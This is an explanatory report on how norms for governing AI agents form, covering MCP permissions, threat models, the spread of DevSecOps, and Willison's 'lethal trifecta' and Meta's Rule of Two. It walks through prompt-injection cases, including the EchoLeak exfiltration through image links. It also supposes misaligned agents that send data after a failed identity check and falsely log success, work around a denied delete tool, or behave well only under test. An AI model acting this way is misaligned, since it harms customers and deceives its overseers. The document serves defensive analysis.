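# How Practitioner Norms for Governing AI Agents Form and Spread

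## AI agents, threat models and practitioner norms

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through software tools, with limited human direction. Companies use agents to write code, answer customers and move data between programs. Because an agent can change files and send messages, the people who run it need rules about what it may do. Developers and security staff have written many of these rules in blog posts, product settings and shared specifications. Such rules are called practitioner norms, which are shared expectations about how to build or run agents that spread among them without first being law. For example, one norm is that a person should approve an agent's email before it is sent.

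### One task, step by step

A language model on its own produces only text. *MCP 2026 changes the rules* (Granados, 2026) describes the user of such a model as its hands, opening the calendar and sending the email while the model suggests steps. An agent carries out those steps itself. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026), a survey of permission systems, defines agents as systems that combine language models with non-AI components to call and run external tools.

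Suppose a support worker at an online shop tells an agent to answer the newest message in the support inbox, which is from Dana Reyes, a customer whose order is late. The agent needs separate tools to read email, look up customer records and send replies. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format for connecting AI applications to other programs that Anthropic introduced in 2024. The worker's application contains an MCP client, and the mailbox and customer database each have an MCP server.

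Under the rules in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the client first sends each server a `tools/list` request. The server returns each tool's name, description and schema, which formally specifies the inputs the tool accepts. The application passes these to the model along with the worker's instruction. The model responds with a tool call, which names a tool and fills in its inputs, such as Dana Reyes's email address for the customer lookup. The client sends the call to the server as a `tools/call` message, the server runs the tool, and the client returns the result to the model, which then produces the next call. The model has no direct access to the mailbox or the database. Every action passes through the client as a short structured message, so a check placed there can stop it.

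Two features of this loop cause a lot of trouble. First, the text of the email enters the model's input next to the worker's instruction, and nothing firmly separates them. Michael and Roesner write that agents "unavoidably conflate instructions and data". Second, the model has to carry details from one call to the next. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists the removal of sessions, which the protocol previously used to tie calls together. A server that needs to connect two calls now returns an identifier, and the model must copy it correctly into the later call.

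Permissions determine which calls can go ahead. A server can limit its tool list to what the user's credentials allow, so that an agent working for someone who isn't allowed to delete records never receives a delete tool. The application can also show a permission prompt, a request that a person approve an action before it runs. The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol advise keeping "a human in the loop with the ability to deny tool invocations", and they advise applications to show the user a call's inputs before sending it, in case it would leak private data. Servers can also pause a call. In the July 2026 release post from Model Context Protocol (2026), Inian Parameshwaran of the database company Supabase said such a pause could be used to confirm the cost of a new project or to confirm a query that would delete data.

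Software can do some of the checking in place of a person. A policy engine is ordinary software, outside the model, that checks proposed actions against written rules. Of the 21 research systems in the survey by Michael and Roesner, twelve enforced permissions deterministically, either through ordinary code or by asking the user to decide. Several others relied on a second AI model or on checking code that an AI had written, and an attacker may be able to fool either one.

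A sandbox is an environment that limits which files, programs and network addresses an agent can reach. The shop could confine its agent to the mail server and the customer database. That would stop the agent from uploading records to an unknown website, but not from sending a harmful reply, because the shop deliberately allows email.

Logs record each call an agent makes, with its inputs, result and time. They don't prevent an action, but they let someone reconstruct it afterwards. The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) deprecated its Logging feature in July 2026, while keeping it working for at least another year. They also moved the tool's name into the header of each web request. According to the MCP release post, this lets a gateway between client and server act on the name without opening the rest of the message. A company can create its records at that gateway.

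### Threat models and five sources of harm

The shop's threat model determines which of these controls it needs. A threat model is a statement of what to protect, who or what might harm it, by what means, and which parts of the system to trust. The shop might write that it wants to protect customer records from strangers who might try to get them through the text of a message to the support address, and that it trusts its staff, its database and the company that supplies the model. Changing one entry changes the controls. For example, if the shop stops trusting the database's server, it can no longer rely on that server's notes about how its tools behave, because MCP clients must treat such notes as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server.

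Designers often don't state a threat model. Michael and Roesner found none in six of their 21 systems. Ten of the other fifteen treated the agent as the adversary, well-meaning but liable to be manipulated or to make things up. Six guarded against third-party tools, two against outside data alone, and one against the agent's provider, with some systems counted more than once. The largest group combines agents tricked by an attacker with agents that made a mistake on their own, and no group covers agents with their own aims. These cases need different remedies, so it helps to distinguish five sources of harm. Any of the five can cause the shop's task to end with Dana Reyes's address and order history reaching a stranger.

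An attacker could write to the support inbox, pose as a customer and include a line telling the agent to look up Dana Reyes and put her details in its reply. If the agent does so, the attacker has carried out a prompt injection, an attack in which an agent follows instructions contained in text it reads. The agent reads strangers' text, can access private records and can send messages out, a combination the developer Simon Willison named the lethal trifecta. A permission prompt helps if the worker reads the outgoing message closely enough to notice the wrong address in it.

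The threat may also come from the worker using the agent. A malicious worker might ask it for the address of a former partner who is a customer. A careless worker might approve the attacker's reply without reading it. This is fairly common, since people often grant too much when prompts overwhelm them, as Michael and Roesner note from earlier research. Requiring the user's approval does not stop a malicious worker, and tighter limits on which records each employee may open would be more effective.

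A mistaken agent can cause harm without an attacker. If the shop has two customers called Dana Reyes, the agent may retrieve the wrong record and send one woman the other's order history. MCP gives some protection against mistakes, since clients should pass a tool's error messages back to the model so that it can correct itself and try again. But looking up the wrong Dana Reyes is a valid call, so the database returns a record and no error.

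A misaligned agent is one whose learned aims differ from what its developers or users intended. For example, a model rewarded in training for closing support cases might learn to pursue closed cases instead of satisfied customers. When a stranger claims to be Dana Reyes and fails the identity check, the agent sends the details anyway, because that ends the conversation, and records that the check succeeded. Clearer instructions would probably fix the mistaken agent, but they might only teach a misaligned one which cases a supervisor reads. A misaligned agent's own notes are also no longer good evidence of what it did.

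Finally, the harm can come from the operator or the model provider. The shop's managers might have the agent copy every customer record to an advertiser, or the provider might keep and reuse the text that passes through its computers. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), an analysis of controls on running AI systems, includes a case of this kind, in which a company that deploys a model can lie about which model it is running. Of the twenty mechanisms Ansari rated, fifteen already had a commercial technical basis in production. But that finding assumes the deployer cooperates, and Ansari rated none of the twenty adequate against a highly capable, state-level deployer. The shop has a similar problem because its managers set the permissions and keep the logs.

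### What makes a rule a norm

*International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998), a political science article on how states come to share rules, defines a norm as a standard of appropriate behaviour for actors with a given identity. For practitioner norms, that identity is professional. For example, a competent developer does not let an agent email customers unchecked. The word "appropriate" distinguishes a norm from a habit. People who break a norm meet disapproval or offer excuses, and the excuses are evidence that the norm exists. Finnemore and Sikkink give the example of the United States explaining why it still needed land mines in South Korea, which would have been unnecessary without an emerging norm against mines. A developer who writes "I know I shouldn't run it like this, but" provides similar evidence.

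A norm can therefore exist while practice lags behind it. When Michael and Roesner tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex prompted the user for approval by default. ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode required approval for every action that a permission covered. In ChatGPT's agent mode, which controls a remote browser, they found no way to set permissions for that browser.

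The rule about approving emails could take other forms. As a law, it would come from a legislature or regulator with the power to punish a breach. As a company policy, it would bind the shop's staff on the authority of their managers, who could drop it at short notice. As a technical standard, it would appear in a published specification of how products must behave to conform or work together. A norm has no single author or official enforcer. It persists because colleagues, code reviewers and customers object when someone ignores it.

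These forms overlap. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), for example, is a technical standard that includes a norm about human approval. Technical specifications conventionally use MUST for a requirement and SHOULD for advice that a builder may set aside with good reason. Under MCP, servers MUST validate the inputs to their tools and limit the rate of calls. Human approval is only a SHOULD, and the protocol requires no particular way of involving the user. The maintainers use stronger language in MCP's general principles, where users "must explicitly consent to and understand all data access and operations". Even so, a product can meet the detailed requirements for tools without ever showing its user an approval prompt.

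### How far the rules come from below

People often call such norms "bottom-up", meaning that they come from those who do the work and not from governments or head offices. That is true by degrees. Changes to MCP go through numbered proposals on a public GitHub site, and the maintainers described the move away from sessions as one of the features that developers requested most. Use is certainly broad. The Model Context Protocol release post gave a figure of nearly half a billion downloads a month for the main software kits, and Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) put monthly downloads above 400 million, four times the level at the start of the year. (Automated systems download such kits over and over, so neither number is a count of developers.)

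But a leading AI lab wrote the first version, and very large companies contribute to the current one. Amazon's cloud division contributed Tasks, an official extension for long-running work. Anna Berenberg of Google Cloud said in the same release post that her company was proud to "continue shaping the future of this open standard". Companies also help explain the standard through AI Alliance (2026), an industry group that covered the draft in a user guide edited by IBM's representative to the group. An independent developer can propose a change, but a cloud company can also pay engineers to write it and present the result to its customers on release day.

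### How norms spread

Finnemore and Sikkink divide the life of a norm into three stages. In the first, emergence, people they call norm entrepreneurs name a problem and try to persuade others that some behaviour is wrong. These entrepreneurs need an organisation to work from, and its other purposes may shape the norm. Economists at the World Bank, for instance, resisted norms about basic human needs because they could not quantify many of the costs and benefits. In software, one such organisation is OWASP (the Open Worldwide Application Security Project), a non-profit community known for its lists of common security risks.

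If enough important actors accept the norm, it reaches a tipping point and the second stage begins, a cascade in which others adopt it quickly. Women's suffrage, the main example, took from 1848 to 1930 to reach twenty states, then spread to some forty-eight more in the next twenty years. Before 1930 no country gave women the vote without strong pressure from its own suffrage organisations. Afterwards countries did so without domestic pressure, because they wanted to gain legitimacy or esteem, or to conform. In the third stage, internalisation, people take the norm for granted and stop discussing it. Many norms never get that far. Temperance, for example, never reached a tipping point, although many of the campaigners against slavery and for women's suffrage also campaigned for it.

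The scheme needs some care outside diplomacy. Finnemore and Sikkink observed that tipping rarely happens before a third of states have adopted a norm, but nobody has a full list of the organisations that run agents, so nobody can tell when a third of them have adopted one. They explained norm entrepreneurs largely by empathy, altruism and belief, whereas a security company that promotes a rule may also sell the product that enforces it. Their idea of a critical state carries over better. A norm about permission prompts means little without the few companies whose agents most people use, just as a ban on land mines meant little without the countries that made them. The suffrage history also suggests caution in treating wide adoption as evidence that a rule works, since late adopters may mainly be following others.

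The sociologists DiMaggio and Powell (2000), in *The iron cage revisited*, a reprint of their 1983 article, argued that coercion, imitation and professional standards make organisations in the same field grow alike even as each tries to change. Harrison (2024), in *Unlocking the “Iron Cage” of Corporate Conformity*, retells one of their cases, the New York public television station WNET. The station depended on government money, lost much of it to budget cuts and had reason not to upset its critics in Washington. Consultants then recommended a more top-down structure, and WNET came to resemble other broadcasters.

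Coercion in this sense includes pressure from any organisation that others depend on. For example, the MCP maintainers have deprecated an older way for applications to register with login services and plan to remove it from a later version. Developers who rely on it will have to switch, even if they dislike the replacement.

People imitate others most when they are unsure what to do. A company building its first agent may choose the Model Context Protocol (MCP) because other companies have. Alex Salazar, a chief executive quoted in the MCP release post, called MCP the default for the enterprise teams his firm works with. It is hard to tell whether a company is copying others or calculating the benefits, because a shared protocol becomes more useful with every company that adopts it.

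People carry professional standards from one job to the next. Security engineers learn the principle of least privilege, under which a program gets only the access it needs. Michael and Roesner list it among the foundations of permission systems that predate AI agents. An engineer with that training will question why the shop's support agent can open every customer's record, even if no manager has asked them to and no rival has set an example. Many such engineers had already practised DevSecOps, which builds security checks into the continuous development and operation of software, and they brought its habits with them.

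## How DevSecOps practices spread

DevSecOps began as an addition to DevOps, in which the developers who write software and the operations staff who keep it running share responsibility for releases. Many companies had kept developers, operations staff and security staff in separate groups. Between 2009 and 2022, the idea of joining them spread from conference talks to US government purchasing rules. Researchers and vendors measured parts of that spread, and their measurements provide some evidence about which practitioner norms take hold.

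### From conference talks to a name

On 23 June 2009, two engineers from the photo-sharing site Flickr gave a talk about releasing changes ten or more times a day. In *10 deploys per day*, Allspaw and Hammond (2009) described a circle of blame in which operations staff refuse changes because the site breaks unexpectedly, the site breaks because nobody tells them anything, and nobody tells them anything because they refuse changes. According to dev2ops' *10+ Deploys Per Day* (2009), Allspaw and Hammond advised making smaller, more frequent changes and using tools and culture to lower the risk of each. In *Dev and Ops Cooperation at Velocity 2009*, Hammond (2009) found this direct advice more natural to give than the "vague handwaving" of earlier talks about designers and developers being nice to each other.

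A month later Debois (2009) announced Devopsdays, a two-day conference to be held in Ghent, Belgium, that October. The name was still new in December, when Allspaw wrote in Kitchen Soap's *Deployment is just a part of dev/ops cooperation, not the whole thing* (2009) that "some people" were calling the trend "Dev/Ops". The conferences made the name popular. According to InfoQ's *DevOps Days Belgium* (2014), the first drew 60 people, the 2014 meeting in Ghent drew over 450, and 18 cities held one that year.

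Security specialists began by trying to persuade people. On 5 February 2010, in *Rugged Software Development*, Corman, Rice and Williams (2010) presented a manifesto in the voice of a developer. It opens "I am rugged - and more importantly, my code is rugged". They wanted to get "beyond the choir", and Dark Reading's *'Rugged' Initiative Brings Secure Software Development To The Masses* reported that they aimed to reach people outside the security industry. But most of the 23 people they thanked for shaping the manifesto worked for security companies or security research firms.

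The campaign faded quickly. A supporter at Securosis, a security research firm, complained of having heard "crickets" since February. In 2012 a developer agreed to attend a Rugged meeting in Washington, then got messages from trusted people calling Rugged a failure. The developer went anyway, but admitted in *Rugged Summit Summary* (2012) to doubts about "a manifesto written to developers by security experts".

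People disagree about who named DevSecOps. *The Five Attributes Needed to Succeed at DevSecOps* (Hulme, 2018) quotes a 2012 post by Neil MacDonald, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, titled "DevOps Needs to Become DevOpsSec". The trade magazine Professional Security credits MacDonald and a colleague with introducing the concept. Shannon Lietz, who led this work at the software company Intuit, said in Venafi's interview *Why We Need DevSecOps* that she started thinking about it around 2010, then bought the domain devsecops.org and wrote a manifesto with others. Both accounts may be true, since MacDonald's post used the term "DevOpsSec" rather than "DevSecOps".

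### How checks got into the build

Lietz had tried Rugged first. Her team downloaded the materials but got stuck applying them because security technology "wasn't lining up against their pipeline", the automated steps that turn a code change into a tested, released program. She said DevSecOps added "more implementation detail".

The detail was often an automated test. SANS's *What Appsec Can Learn from Devops* describes gauntlt, a testing framework that James Wickett presented at a Devopsdays conference. Teams could add it to their pipelines to run security tests automatically. The same article praises two engineers at the online marketplace Etsy for explaining how their company built security into development, release and monitoring. Other teams could copy these practices from a talk and a free tool, without hiring anyone. Lietz later said that moving scanning into the pipeline was probably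 the biggest change she had seen.

A pipeline check also depends less on goodwill than a manifesto does. Rugged required each developer to choose to follow it, and to keep following it under deadline. Once one person on a team adds a check to the pipeline, it runs on everyone's code, and a colleague who wants to skip it has to turn it off where others can see.

Vendors spread the term further. In *10 Things to Get Right for Successful DevSecOps*, Tenable, which makes vulnerability scanners, promoted an October 2017 Gartner report that recommended, among other things, scanning all open-source components for known flaws. Lietz maintained that DevSecOps was "not vendor led", though in an interview on a security vendor's website. Cisco adapted the devsecops.org manifesto to its own business.

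For the first several years, nearly all the writing on DevSecOps came from people who practised or sold it, and academic studies mostly came later. Zhao, Clear and Lal (2024), in *Identifying the primary dimensions of DevSecOps*, note that a 2017 literature review found two academic sources and 50 from practitioners. Their own review, of work from 2012 to 2021, included 104 academic studies and 43 practitioner sources.

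### Dependency scanning, from free tool to default

A dependency is outside code that a program uses, usually an open-source library. A dependency scanner lists the libraries in a project, with their versions, and compares the list with public databases of known flaws. This check suits automation because it does not depend on what the program is for.

In the early 2010s, Jeremy Long, an OWASP volunteer, released a free scanner called Dependency-Check. The 2013 edition of OWASP's Top 10, its list of the main security risks in web applications, gave vulnerable components their own entry. In 2014, the Heartbleed flaw in OpenSSL, an encryption library used by much of the web, gave companies a reason to find out which libraries they were running.

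Until then, developers had to get a scanner themselves. In November 2017 GitHub, the largest site for hosting code, began scanning public projects and alerting their owners without being asked. In 2018 npm, the standard tool for installing JavaScript libraries, started checking for known flaws every time a developer installed something. By March 2018, *OWASP Top 10 2017* (Johansson, 2018) advised teams to have the pipeline apply the rule "Warn if outdated, break if vulnerable".

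The default guaranteed only that developers would see a warning, and many companies had no rule about what to do next. The *2019 DevSecOps Community Survey* (Weeks, 2019) reported that 38% of respondents with mature DevOps practices had no policy on open-source components or ignored the one they had, compared with 75% of those with no DevOps practice. Weeks worked for Sonatype, which sells tools for managing such components.

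### Supply-chain rules and the government as customer

A dependency scanner finds known flaws, but not an attacker tampering with a program while its maker is building it. In the SolarWinds attack, discovered in December 2020, intruders hid malicious code in updates to a network-management product, and US government agencies were among the customers who installed them. President Biden responded on 12 May 2021 with Executive Order 14028, which used the government's position as a large buyer of software.

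The order promoted the software bill of materials, a list of the components inside a program, and the Commerce Department published its minimum contents that July. The order also led the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to revise its Secure Software Development Framework, and NIST published the revision in February 2022. NIST drew most of the content from existing documents, which it cites next to each practice. These include OWASP's maturity model and the Building Security In Maturity Model (BSIMM), a catalogue of what companies already do about software security. In September 2022 the White House budget office told agencies to use software only from producers who attested that they followed the framework's practices.

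So suppliers now had to sign for a practice that had begun as a habit in engineering teams. That obligation depended on the customer continuing to ask for it, and in January 2026 the budget office withdrew the government-wide requirement and let each agency decide what assurance it wanted.

In June 2021, Google published SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a voluntary framework based on its internal practice. SLSA covers provenance, a record of which source code and which build system produced a program. Version 1.0, from 2023, has three levels for builds. The first requires the record to exist, and the second requires a hosted build service to sign it. The third also requires the service to prevent builds from interfering with one another or accessing the signing key. A customer can then check that a program came from the expected source code and build system, though the code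 may still contain mistakes.

### How much companies adopted

The best measurements come from BSIMM. Since 2008 its assessors have visited companies and recorded which security activities they carry out. An assessment takes about a month of a consultant's work, including some 20 interviews. The company gets a scorecard that compares it with similar companies. This probably helps to spread the practices, because a company unsure how much security is enough can see what its peers do, which fits DiMaggio and Powell's account of organisations imitating each other under uncertainty.

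*Infiltrating Security into Development* (Weir, Migues and colleagues, 2021) analysed 322 of these assessments, covering 211 companies with about 675,000 developers. Of the 121 activities BSIMM then listed, the researchers classed 43 as developers' work. They found no consistent growth in use before 2015. From 2015 to 2020, the use of activities that prevent flaws roughly doubled, and the use of activities that detect them rose by about 30%. Twelve activities dominated, and companies tended to adopt them first and together. Ten of the twelve were about finding or responding to flaws.

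These companies are not typical, since every one had a dedicated software security group and was willing to spend money and staff time on the assessment. The median company had 800 developers, and 79% were based in the Americas. Only 70 of the 211 had more than one assessment, so much of the apparent trend comes from comparing different companies in different years. The researchers chose their tests of the rise since 2015 after seeing the data. Two of the four worked for Synopsys, the company behind BSIMM, and confidentiality agreements prevent outsiders from checking the calculations.

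A security activity's popularity is weak evidence that it is cost-effective, because popularity seems to depend partly on how easily a security manager can justify the spending. Weir and colleagues infer that the most-used activities are likely to be the most cost-effective, but their own explanation of when companies adopt each activity counts against this. Companies can easily justify paying to fix a flaw they have just found, but prevention is harder to justify because nobody can point to the flaws it stopped. Companies therefore tend to adopt prevention later, even though research that Weir and colleagues cite found it more cost-effective.

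Estimates of adoption also vary with who does the assessing. In the 2019 Sonatype survey, 53% of respondents with mature DevOps practices said their organisation kept a complete software bill of materials, as did 21% of those with no DevOps practice. BSIMM's assessors found an inventory with an operations bill of materials in 8% of assessments since 2015, and a process for identifying open-source code in 41%. The two sources use different definitions and cover different companies, but some of the gap probably arises because survey respondents rated their own organisations.

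The same caution applies to DevSecOps as a whole. In a forecast included in Techwire's *Integrating Security Into the DevSecOps Toolchain*, Gartner predicted that 90% of software projects would "claim to be following" it by 2022, up from 40% in 2019. Zhao and colleagues report that in a 2022 survey by the training organisation SANS, 58% of organisations had adopted DevSecOps to some extent, and another 18% called their own adoption "spurious".

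None of these figures shows that the practices made software safer. In the Sonatype survey, 27% of respondents with mature practices reported a breach through an open-source component in the past year, compared with 21% of those with none. Weeks suspected that the less mature organisations were not noticing their breaches. That is plausible, but if more reported breaches are taken as a sign of better awareness, the survey cannot be used to judge whether the practices work.

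### Why developers skip security work

The most stable result in the Sonatype surveys was the share of developers who thought security was important but lacked time for it, which was 50% in 2017 and 48% in both 2018 and 2019. The exact level is uncertain because respondents chose to take part and a vendor wrote the questions. But the share barely changed during years when BSIMM's assessors were recording more security activity. One explanation is that much of the growth came from automation rather than extra effort by developers.

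Interviews give a better idea of what happens inside a team. *Security in the Software Development Lifecycle* (Assal and Chiasson, 2018) draws on interviews with 13 developers about 15 teams at different North American companies. Six teams considered security in most stages of their work, and nine barely considered it or ignored it. Company size did not seem to explain the difference. The team from the smallest company in the study did much better than the team from the largest company among those nine.

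Managers' priorities often explained how much attention a team paid to security. One developer asked her manager about security and heard that it "is not something we focus on right now". Another team tested for security only before an outside audit, and its developer said they would not have bothered otherwise. A third started paying attention to security after a newly hired tester tried to break the product and found a serious problem. Teams responded more to flaws in their own products than to news of famous flaws elsewhere. In one of the careful teams, developers expected consequences for security flaws: "If they find a security issue, then you will be in trouble."

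In *DASP*, Larios-Vargas, Elazhary and colleagues (2022) interviewed 28 practitioners and identified 33 drivers of the adoption of security practices. They sorted these using a model from behavioural science in which people act when they have the capability, opportunity and motivation. A training course will change little for a developer who knows how to review code for flaws and wants to do it, but has no time in the schedule.

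Assal and Chiasson were also sceptical of the rules themselves. They condensed the main guides into twelve best practices and noted that most came from industry and not all had empirical support. Following them could require a small team to reorganise who does what. The teams thought it was reasonable to skip some practices, given the effort involved and the likely benefit.

### Who sets the list: OWASP's Top 10

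OWASP first published its Top 10 list of security problems in 2003. According to Waratek, a security vendor, OWASP ranked the problems by how common they were until 2010, when it began ranking them by risk. Security companies built the list into their products, and TechBeacon's *OWASP's Top Ten update* describes makers of vulnerability scanners and bug-bounty sites using it to classify what they find. A change to the list therefore changes what many tools report.

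The list also gained some contractual force through the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard, which card companies enforce through banks and which businesses that handle card payments must meet. For years, the standard's rule on secure coding cited OWASP's guidance as an example of industry practice. The flaws it required developers to address, such as injection and cross-site scripting, overlapped heavily with the Top 10. Companies also had to follow current best practice when such guidance changed, so a few volunteers could influence the obligations of every business that took cards online.

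This made the April 2017 draft a serious matter. One of its two new entries, A7, was "Insufficient Attack Protection", which called for every application to detect, respond to and block attacks. *OWASP Top10 2017 draft released* (2017) repeated the accusation that Contrast Security had lobbied for the entry, which described a problem its product solved. Jeff Williams, one of the list's two original leaders and an author of the Rugged manifesto, had co-founded the company. Johansson summarised the complaint as being that the entry amounted to "failure to buy a tool", and that one vendor both set the standard and owned the market for the tool. NetSPI's *Application Self Protection* warned that the entry could affect other regulations.

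Some people with no obvious stake in the entry defended it. *OWASP Top 10 A7 Thoughts* (2017) argued that nearly every application already protects itself in a small way, by locking an account after too many wrong passwords, and that the entry did not require anyone to buy a product. The staff member responsible for OWASP's projects saw no breach of its rules, and wrote that the call for data had been public since May 2016, that the data were on GitHub, and that every edition has "perceived winners and losers" among vendors (OWASP, 2017). Williams replied in Contrast Security's *Adding "A7* that respected people were on both sides.

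Perhaps the most telling objection to A7 came from Waratek, which sold the same type of product as Contrast Security and could have profited from the entry. Waratek argued that the absence of a product is not a vulnerability, and that even an apparent conflict of interest would damage the list's credibility. The list was useful to vendors because customers thought it was neutral.

Williams and his co-leader Dave Wichers stepped down in late May. Their four successors, whom OWASP (2017) later named, reopened the call for data and changed how the list was made. Under the rules in OWASP's *Top 10-2017 Methodology and Data* (2017), practitioners could choose up to two entries on emerging problems by survey. The other entries would be based on data about flaws that testers had found in real applications. According to Johansson, more than 500 people answered the survey and the data covered over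 114,000 applications.

The final list replaced both disputed entries with two chosen by the survey, one of which was "Insufficient Logging & Monitoring". Like A7, it describes a missing defence rather than a flaw in code ("a missing or ineffective control", in Johansson's slides). Despite the earlier objection to that kind of entry, practitioners accepted it after the procedure changed and hundreds of their peers voted for it.

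OWASP kept the combination of data and survey for later editions, and Andrew van der Stock, who led the 2017 rescue, told IBM that the thinking behind the 2021 edition began in 2017. Both sources have weaknesses. Much of the data comes from companies that sell testing, such as Veracode and Checkmarx, so it covers the flaws their tools can detect. The survey can catch newer problems, but its respondents are people who follow OWASP closely enough to vote. OWASP has to make the same choice about data and surveys for its lists on language models and agents, with a much shorter history of flaws to count.

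### What carries over to AI agents

If agent norms spread as these did, the rules that reach most projects will be the ones a large platform turns on by default. Manifestos about responsible agents will probably have as little effect as Rugged did, unless someone turns them into a check that runs during ordinary work. Companies may well start with logs and alerts and only later limit what their agents can access, since it is easier to get money for a problem that has already happened. Many more companies will say they govern their agents than an assessor would find doing it. Developers who have no time for security reviews are also unlikely to read permission prompts carefully, so a rule that depends on their attention is unlikely to work.

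The comparison with DevSecOps is less useful for predicting whether checks on agents will work. Dependency scanning works because a given version of a library has the same flaw wherever it runs, so one person who finds it can warn everyone else. An agent's behaviour depends on its model, instructions and whatever text it reads, so the support agent at the online shop could pass every test in the pipeline and still send Dana Reyes's address to the wrong person the next day.

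Ordinary software also does not pursue goals, so a vulnerable library will not try to get around a pipeline that blocks it. An agent told to clear old records but denied the delete tool may write a script that empties the table, simply to complete its task. A misaligned agent might go further and behave well only while someone is testing it. Some malicious software similarly stays inactive until it reaches its target, but a person wrote that behaviour into the code, where an analyst may find it. An SLSA-style provenance record could establish which training run produced a model, but not what aims the model had learned.

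## How developer blogs turn warnings into rules

The programmer Simon Willison gave prompt injection its name in 2022, but it took him until 2025 to find a rule about it that other people could easily apply. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025), a blog post of 16 June, he advised against letting one agent combine three things:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any text or image that an attacker could control
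- the ability to communicate externally in a way that could carry stolen data out

Stealing data requires all three conditions because the attacker has to get instructions into the model's input, have the agent reach something worth stealing, and get the data out. The online shop's support agent meets all three. If it read only messages from staff, a stranger could not instruct it. If it had no access to the customer database, it would have nothing to leak, and if it could not send email outside the shop, Dana Reyes's address would stay inside. Any one of these changes would prevent the theft even if the model obeyed every malicious instruction it read.

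Willison distrusts the alternative, which is to filter out the malicious text. Companies that sell such filters often claim to catch 95% of attacks, which he called "very much a failing grade" in web security, because attackers can keep rewording a message until it gets through. Later research supported him. Willison (2025) recounted in *Prompt injection* that 14 researchers, some of them from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences in *The Attacker Moves Second*. By adapting their attacks to each defence, they beat most of them more than 90% of the time, although the designers of most had reported that almost no attacks succeeded.

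### The three conditions in EchoLeak

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant in Microsoft's office software that can read a user's email and files. Researchers at Aim Labs told Microsoft about it in January 2025, and Microsoft finished the patch in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. The flaw scored 9.3 out of 10 for severity, but The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* reported no evidence that anyone had exploited it maliciously.

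*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) traced the theft to a single email from an outsider. The attacker, who has no access to Copilot, sends an employee a message containing instructions. When the employee later asks Copilot for sensitive information, the answer includes an image whose web address contains that information. The employee's software sends the address to an outside server to load the image, without the employee clicking on anything.

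The email was the untrusted content, and the employee's files and messages were the private data. Loading the image was the external communication, although few people would think of it as sending a message. The attack got past Microsoft's existing software for detecting injected instructions, its link filter and its limits on where images could come from.

Removing any one condition would have stopped the attack. Copilot could have ignored email from outside the company or had no access to private files, but either change would have made it much less useful. Users would have lost little if it had blocked all outside images. Microsoft tried to do this by limiting images, but the limits left a gap. Willison considers external communication generally the easiest condition to remove.

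### From incidents to a rule

Willison's post listed 14 similar cases from before EchoLeak, from ChatGPT in April 2023 to ChatGPT Operator, OpenAI's web-browsing agent, in February 2025. Vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by closing the route the data had taken. Each case therefore looked like a bug in one company's product, and developers who didn't use that product had little reason to care.

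The rule took shape on Willison's blog over about three weeks. On 23 May 2025, in a post about GitLab's chatbot, he described the three conditions and wrote that he had "seen this pattern so many times now", but he didn't name it. Three days later he called the same combination in GitHub's MCP server "the lethal trifecta for prompt injection". On 11 June, in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, he reported another case of the trifecta. Five days later he published the full essay. He addressed it to anyone who uses an agent with tools, since no vendor can fix a combination of tools that users assemble themselves.

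Many people assumed that Willison's earlier term, "prompt injection", meant typing a trick prompt into a chatbot to make it produce something embarrassing, so they dismissed it as the vendor's problem. People can't easily guess what his later term, "lethal trifecta", means, so they have to look up the conditions it refers to. Aim Labs proposed the term "LLM Scope Violation" for what the EchoLeak email did, but Willison replied that the pattern was not new and did not need a new term.

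The three conditions also serve as a test that a developer can usually apply by going through a list of the agent's tools, without buying a scanner or knowing how the model works. Willison applied it to one product after another, including Atlassian's MCP server in June, Supabase's in July, and Notion's and Salesforce's agents in September. His blog now has 30 posts tagged with the term.

One reader on LessWrong, a forum where many members worry that advanced AI could kill everyone, objected to the name "lethal trifecta" because the trifecta wasn't lethal. The reader found it disturbing that someone would use the word as though they had never thought about such risks. Another member replied with a definition from ChatGPT, which said that security researchers call something lethal if it irreversibly compromises a system. The first reader had not known that usage. Other misunderstandings may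 be harder to notice. When security staff call an agent malicious, they usually mean that an attacker has taken it over, but LessWrong members might think they mean it has harmful aims of its own.

### What Meta changed

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two*, published on 31 October 2025, turned the warning into a requirement. Meta credited both Willison and a rule from Chromium, the open-source project behind the Chrome browser. To reduce bugs in how programs handle memory, Chromium's *The Rule Of 2* allows programmers to combine at most two of three things: untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe programming language and high privilege. Chrome's security team enforces this by generally refusing to approve code that has all three. Meta's post offers its framework to other companies without anyone to enforce it.

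| | Willison | Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Exposure to untrusted content | Can process untrustworthy inputs |
| Access | Access to private data | Access to sensitive systems or private data |
| Effect | Can communicate externally | Can change state or communicate externally |

The trifecta and Meta's rule have the same input condition, but Meta's other two conditions are broader. In Meta's rule, "change state" means altering something that lasts, such as a file or an order. Suppose a stranger's email tells the shop's agent to cancel Dana Reyes's order. No data leaves the shop, so the trifecta does not cover this attack. Meta's rule does, because the agent reads strangers' text, has access to the order system and can change it. Willison welcomed the addition because he had come to see the trifecta's restriction to data theft as its one problem.

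Willison advised users to avoid the combination entirely, but Meta also added an exception. Under its rule, an agent "must satisfy no more than two" of the conditions within a session unless a person or another reliable check supervises it. The rule applies only until research lets developers reliably detect and refuse prompt injection.

The exception makes the rule easier to adopt but probably weaker, because the shop could leave its agent unchanged and rely on the worker's approval. Meta acknowledged this weakness, giving the example of a user who blindly confirms a warning.

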